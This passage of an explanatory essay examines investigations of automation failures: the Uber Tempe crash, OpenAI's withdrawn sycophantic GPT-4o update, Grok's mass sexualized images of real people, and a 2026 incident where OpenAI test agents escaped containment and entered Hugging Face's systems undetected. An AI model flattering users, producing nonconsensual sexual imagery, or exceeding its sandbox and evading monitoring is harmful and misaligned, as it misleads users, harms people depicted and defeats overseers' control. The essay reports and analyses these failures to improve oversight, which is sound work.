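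Trade secrecy is the easiest objection to answer, since auditors in other industries routinely sign confidentiality agreements. But Strauss and colleagues note that companies that give academics access often require them to get approval before publishing. An agreement can reasonably protect a training method, but letting the company suppress an embarrassing failure rate would defeat the purpose of the audit.

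The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks", and that other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its access as a vetted researcher to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

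On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must assess risks including effects on minors and on users' mental well-being. An outside auditor must examine the service every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

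It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these rules cover. The Commission classed it as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Researchers have a fairly clear claim to data on how ChatGPT chooses news sources. They would find it harder to get the data needed to check the estimate of 1.2 million people, and the right to public data would hardly help because those conversations are private.

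## Investigations of failures

Investigators can learn from usage data that a failure is common and still not know how it happens. To find out, they reconstruct a single failure from recordings, documents and interviews. Three well-documented failures involved a self-driving car, a chatbot and an image generator. Four questions apply to each: what the software did, what people and organisations did, which safeguard or test should have caught the problem, and what changed afterwards.

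### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A division of Uber was testing its own driving software in the car, a Volvo, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the software's record of the last seconds before the crash.

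| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
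| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The software failed to predict her path, mainly because it discarded her earlier positions every time it changed its classification. Detecting movement takes at least two positions, so after each change she looked stationary again. The software also based its predictions on the type of object, and it expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane. To predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, it would have had to consistently recognise her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

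When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she received no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

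A rough calculation shows what this design cost. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), and its recorded speeds put it about 22 metres away. The software limited braking to 7 m/s², although police found that the car could manage an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. The stopping distances are

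19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres at the software's limit

19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres at the car's own limit

Full braking at that moment might therefore have barely stopped the car in time. Even braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to under 20. Both estimates ignore the time brakes take to build up force, and the software also limited how quickly that force could build. After the one-second pause, less than 4 metres remained.

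The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

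The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made the operator's job harder in autumn 2017 by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, and although managers rarely watched the recordings, they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in less than a year. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this hazard, but its software designers had not properly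 allowed for it. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan, and Arizona did not require it to apply for permission to run the tests.

The Volvo's brakes, a second operator, or a manager who checked the recordings could have prevented the death. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross there and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors. It also noted that people monitor automation very poorly, and do worse when the automation seldom fails. This complacency is closely related to automation bias. Uber's design depended on the operator in the situations where she would have the least practice, and the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

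Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer paused before braking. Uber also created a separate safety department. By the time of the NTSB's report, Arizona still had no process for approving tests on the basis of safety.

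### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most of them used, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was shorter and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, described how this had happened. In one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along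 with newer data and changes to the model's use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a user asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 40% of the total, the candid answer wins:

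candid: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

flattering: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

If they count for 50%, the totals are 0.65 and 0.70, and training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed and both measure something worth having.

OpenAI's test results before release were mostly good. The standard evaluations showed no cause for concern, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm from malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

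The user trial was an especially weak safeguard because it measured success by users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. These measures were close to what the new signal had trained the model to achieve. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial whether or not its advice was good. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar bias in Claude users' ratings.

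Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Their impressions conflicted with the favourable metrics, and OpenAI released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

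OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the user trial looks good and the only evidence against the release is a tester's judgement. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of each update. The promise to act on testers' judgement is probably the most useful, because a test for sycophancy will not detect other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

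### Grok and the photographs of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and Grok posts the result where anyone can see it.

The trouble followed a series of product decisions. TechSpot reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X offered users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the following nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users had asked Grok to undress women and children or put them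 in sexual poses.

X took more than two weeks to introduce effective restrictions. By 3 January, the Grok account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited the feature to paying customers, but Futurism noted that they could still use it to undress people in images. On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could also still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website.

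X placed the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The threat may deter some people, but the consequences come only after the image exists, and in this case Grok had already published it.

### Counting the images

Three groups estimated the scale of the problem. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used posts from the last week of December, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

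| Study | Images examined | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | 65% were sexualised, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

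The percentages differ partly because the studies used different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, whereas CCDH also counted images of men and children, and included people in swimwear. All three studies found that such images made up a large share of Grok's output. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 at its peak in 2023.

The best-known figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is much less certain than the totals. CCDH found 101 in its sample, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* helps to show by giving the sample and the overall total. Each sampled image stands for about 231 others, so

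101 × 231 ≈ 23,000

This estimate has a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone, and errors in judging a person's age from a picture would widen it. AI Forensics found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes images that were not sexualised.

According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also cautioned that it had not looked at the prompts or the original photographs, or established whether anyone had consented. Some of the pictures may show adults who, like Musk, were happy to share them. Later accounts often omitted this caveat. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the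 EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents an estimate as a minimum and treats a researcher's category as a legal one.

### What regulators have done about Grok

A risk assessment before the feature's release should have caught the problem. A small team that tried the feature on photographs of clothed people would probably have found the fault on the first day, since users needed only a plain request. British and European law both require such assessments. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, explains that the investigation covers whether X updated its assessment before making a significant change, took steps to prevent illegal images and removed them quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in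 serious cases, ask a court to block the service in Britain.

The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that this investigation also covers whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them. The Commission had already ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

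Both investigations have been slow. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. Its investigation of X was still open when it published an update in mid-October (Ofcom, 2026). In early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Commission's case. She asks whether Europe needs more rules on AI or better enforcement of its existing ones. The Grok case gives some support to better enforcement, because the duty to assess risks existed before X released the feature. However, a ban on the tools is easier to enforce, because a regulator does not have to prove that a risk assessment was inadequate.

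### When a better model would have been enough

The GPT-4o failure comes closest to a fault in the model alone. OpenAI restored the old model, and users did not have to change their behavior. But OpenAI already had the better model when it released the worse one. To avoid the mistake, it needed either a test that detected sycophancy, which engineers could have built, or a rule that let uneasy testers stop the release, which only managers could have made.

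A more capable model would not have prevented the Grok case, and might have made the fake photographs more convincing. Grok was mostly doing what users asked, and xAI and X had decided which requests to allow. When X tightened the rules on its own site, Grok's app and website kept producing the images because the company had chosen not to restrict them there. The remedy was still partly technical, because software can be set to reject every request to undress someone in a photograph. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this kind of blanket rule for nudity.

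The Tempe crash showed a need for work on both the software and the safeguards around it. When Uber simulated the crash with its later software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. But experimental software will have other undiscovered faults, so the people and equipment around it must be able to handle them. Each of Uber's decisions had a practical reason: the pause reduced false alarms, switching off the Volvo's brakes avoided interference, and a new tablet had made the second operator's task easier. Together, these decisions left one distracted person as the only protection, an example of the hazardous interactions described in system-safety theory.

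Containment and monitoring both failed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another on a large scale. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Better training might make agents less likely to exceed their task, but developers that test them still need effective containment, and monitoring that detects an attack before the victim reports it.

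### Hindsight, selection and self-investigation

Investigators already know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The testers' unease about GPT-4o, for example, seems decisive now. Suppose testers felt vaguely uneasy about 30 of every 100 updates, including four of the five harmful ones. Blocking all 30 would stop four harmful updates and delay 26 good ones. That could still be a sensible policy, but studying one bad update would not show how many good ones the policy would delay. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well.

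Reports also concentrate on failures with dramatic results. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Nobody was crossing, so nothing happened, and nobody would have investigated if the later crash had not killed someone. Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, the company had recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The Tempe report alone therefore gives a poor idea of how these cars usually fail. Investigating ordinary trips and near misses too would help, though few companies publish records of them.

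The quality of a report also depends on who writes it. The operator told the NTSB she had been using the car's work tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records and the streaming service records obtained by police contradicted her. The NTSB still relied on Uber for the driving data, though it checked what it could against the Volvo's own recorders. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide what happened.

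OpenAI investigated its own GPT-4o update, and its first account did not mention the testers' doubts or the decision to release the model despite them. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called that account "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. The second account is more believable because it admits an embarrassing decision. But OpenAI chose what to include, and it published neither the test scores nor an estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

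X and xAI did not answer the New York Times's questions about Grok, so outsiders had to work from public posts and could not count the images people made privately in the app. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X had also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent.

Outside investigators can work alongside a company, as the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Each published its own report on the same day as OpenAI's, about six weeks after the attack, so readers could compare the three accounts. Unlike the NTSB, neither organisation has a legal mandate to investigate.
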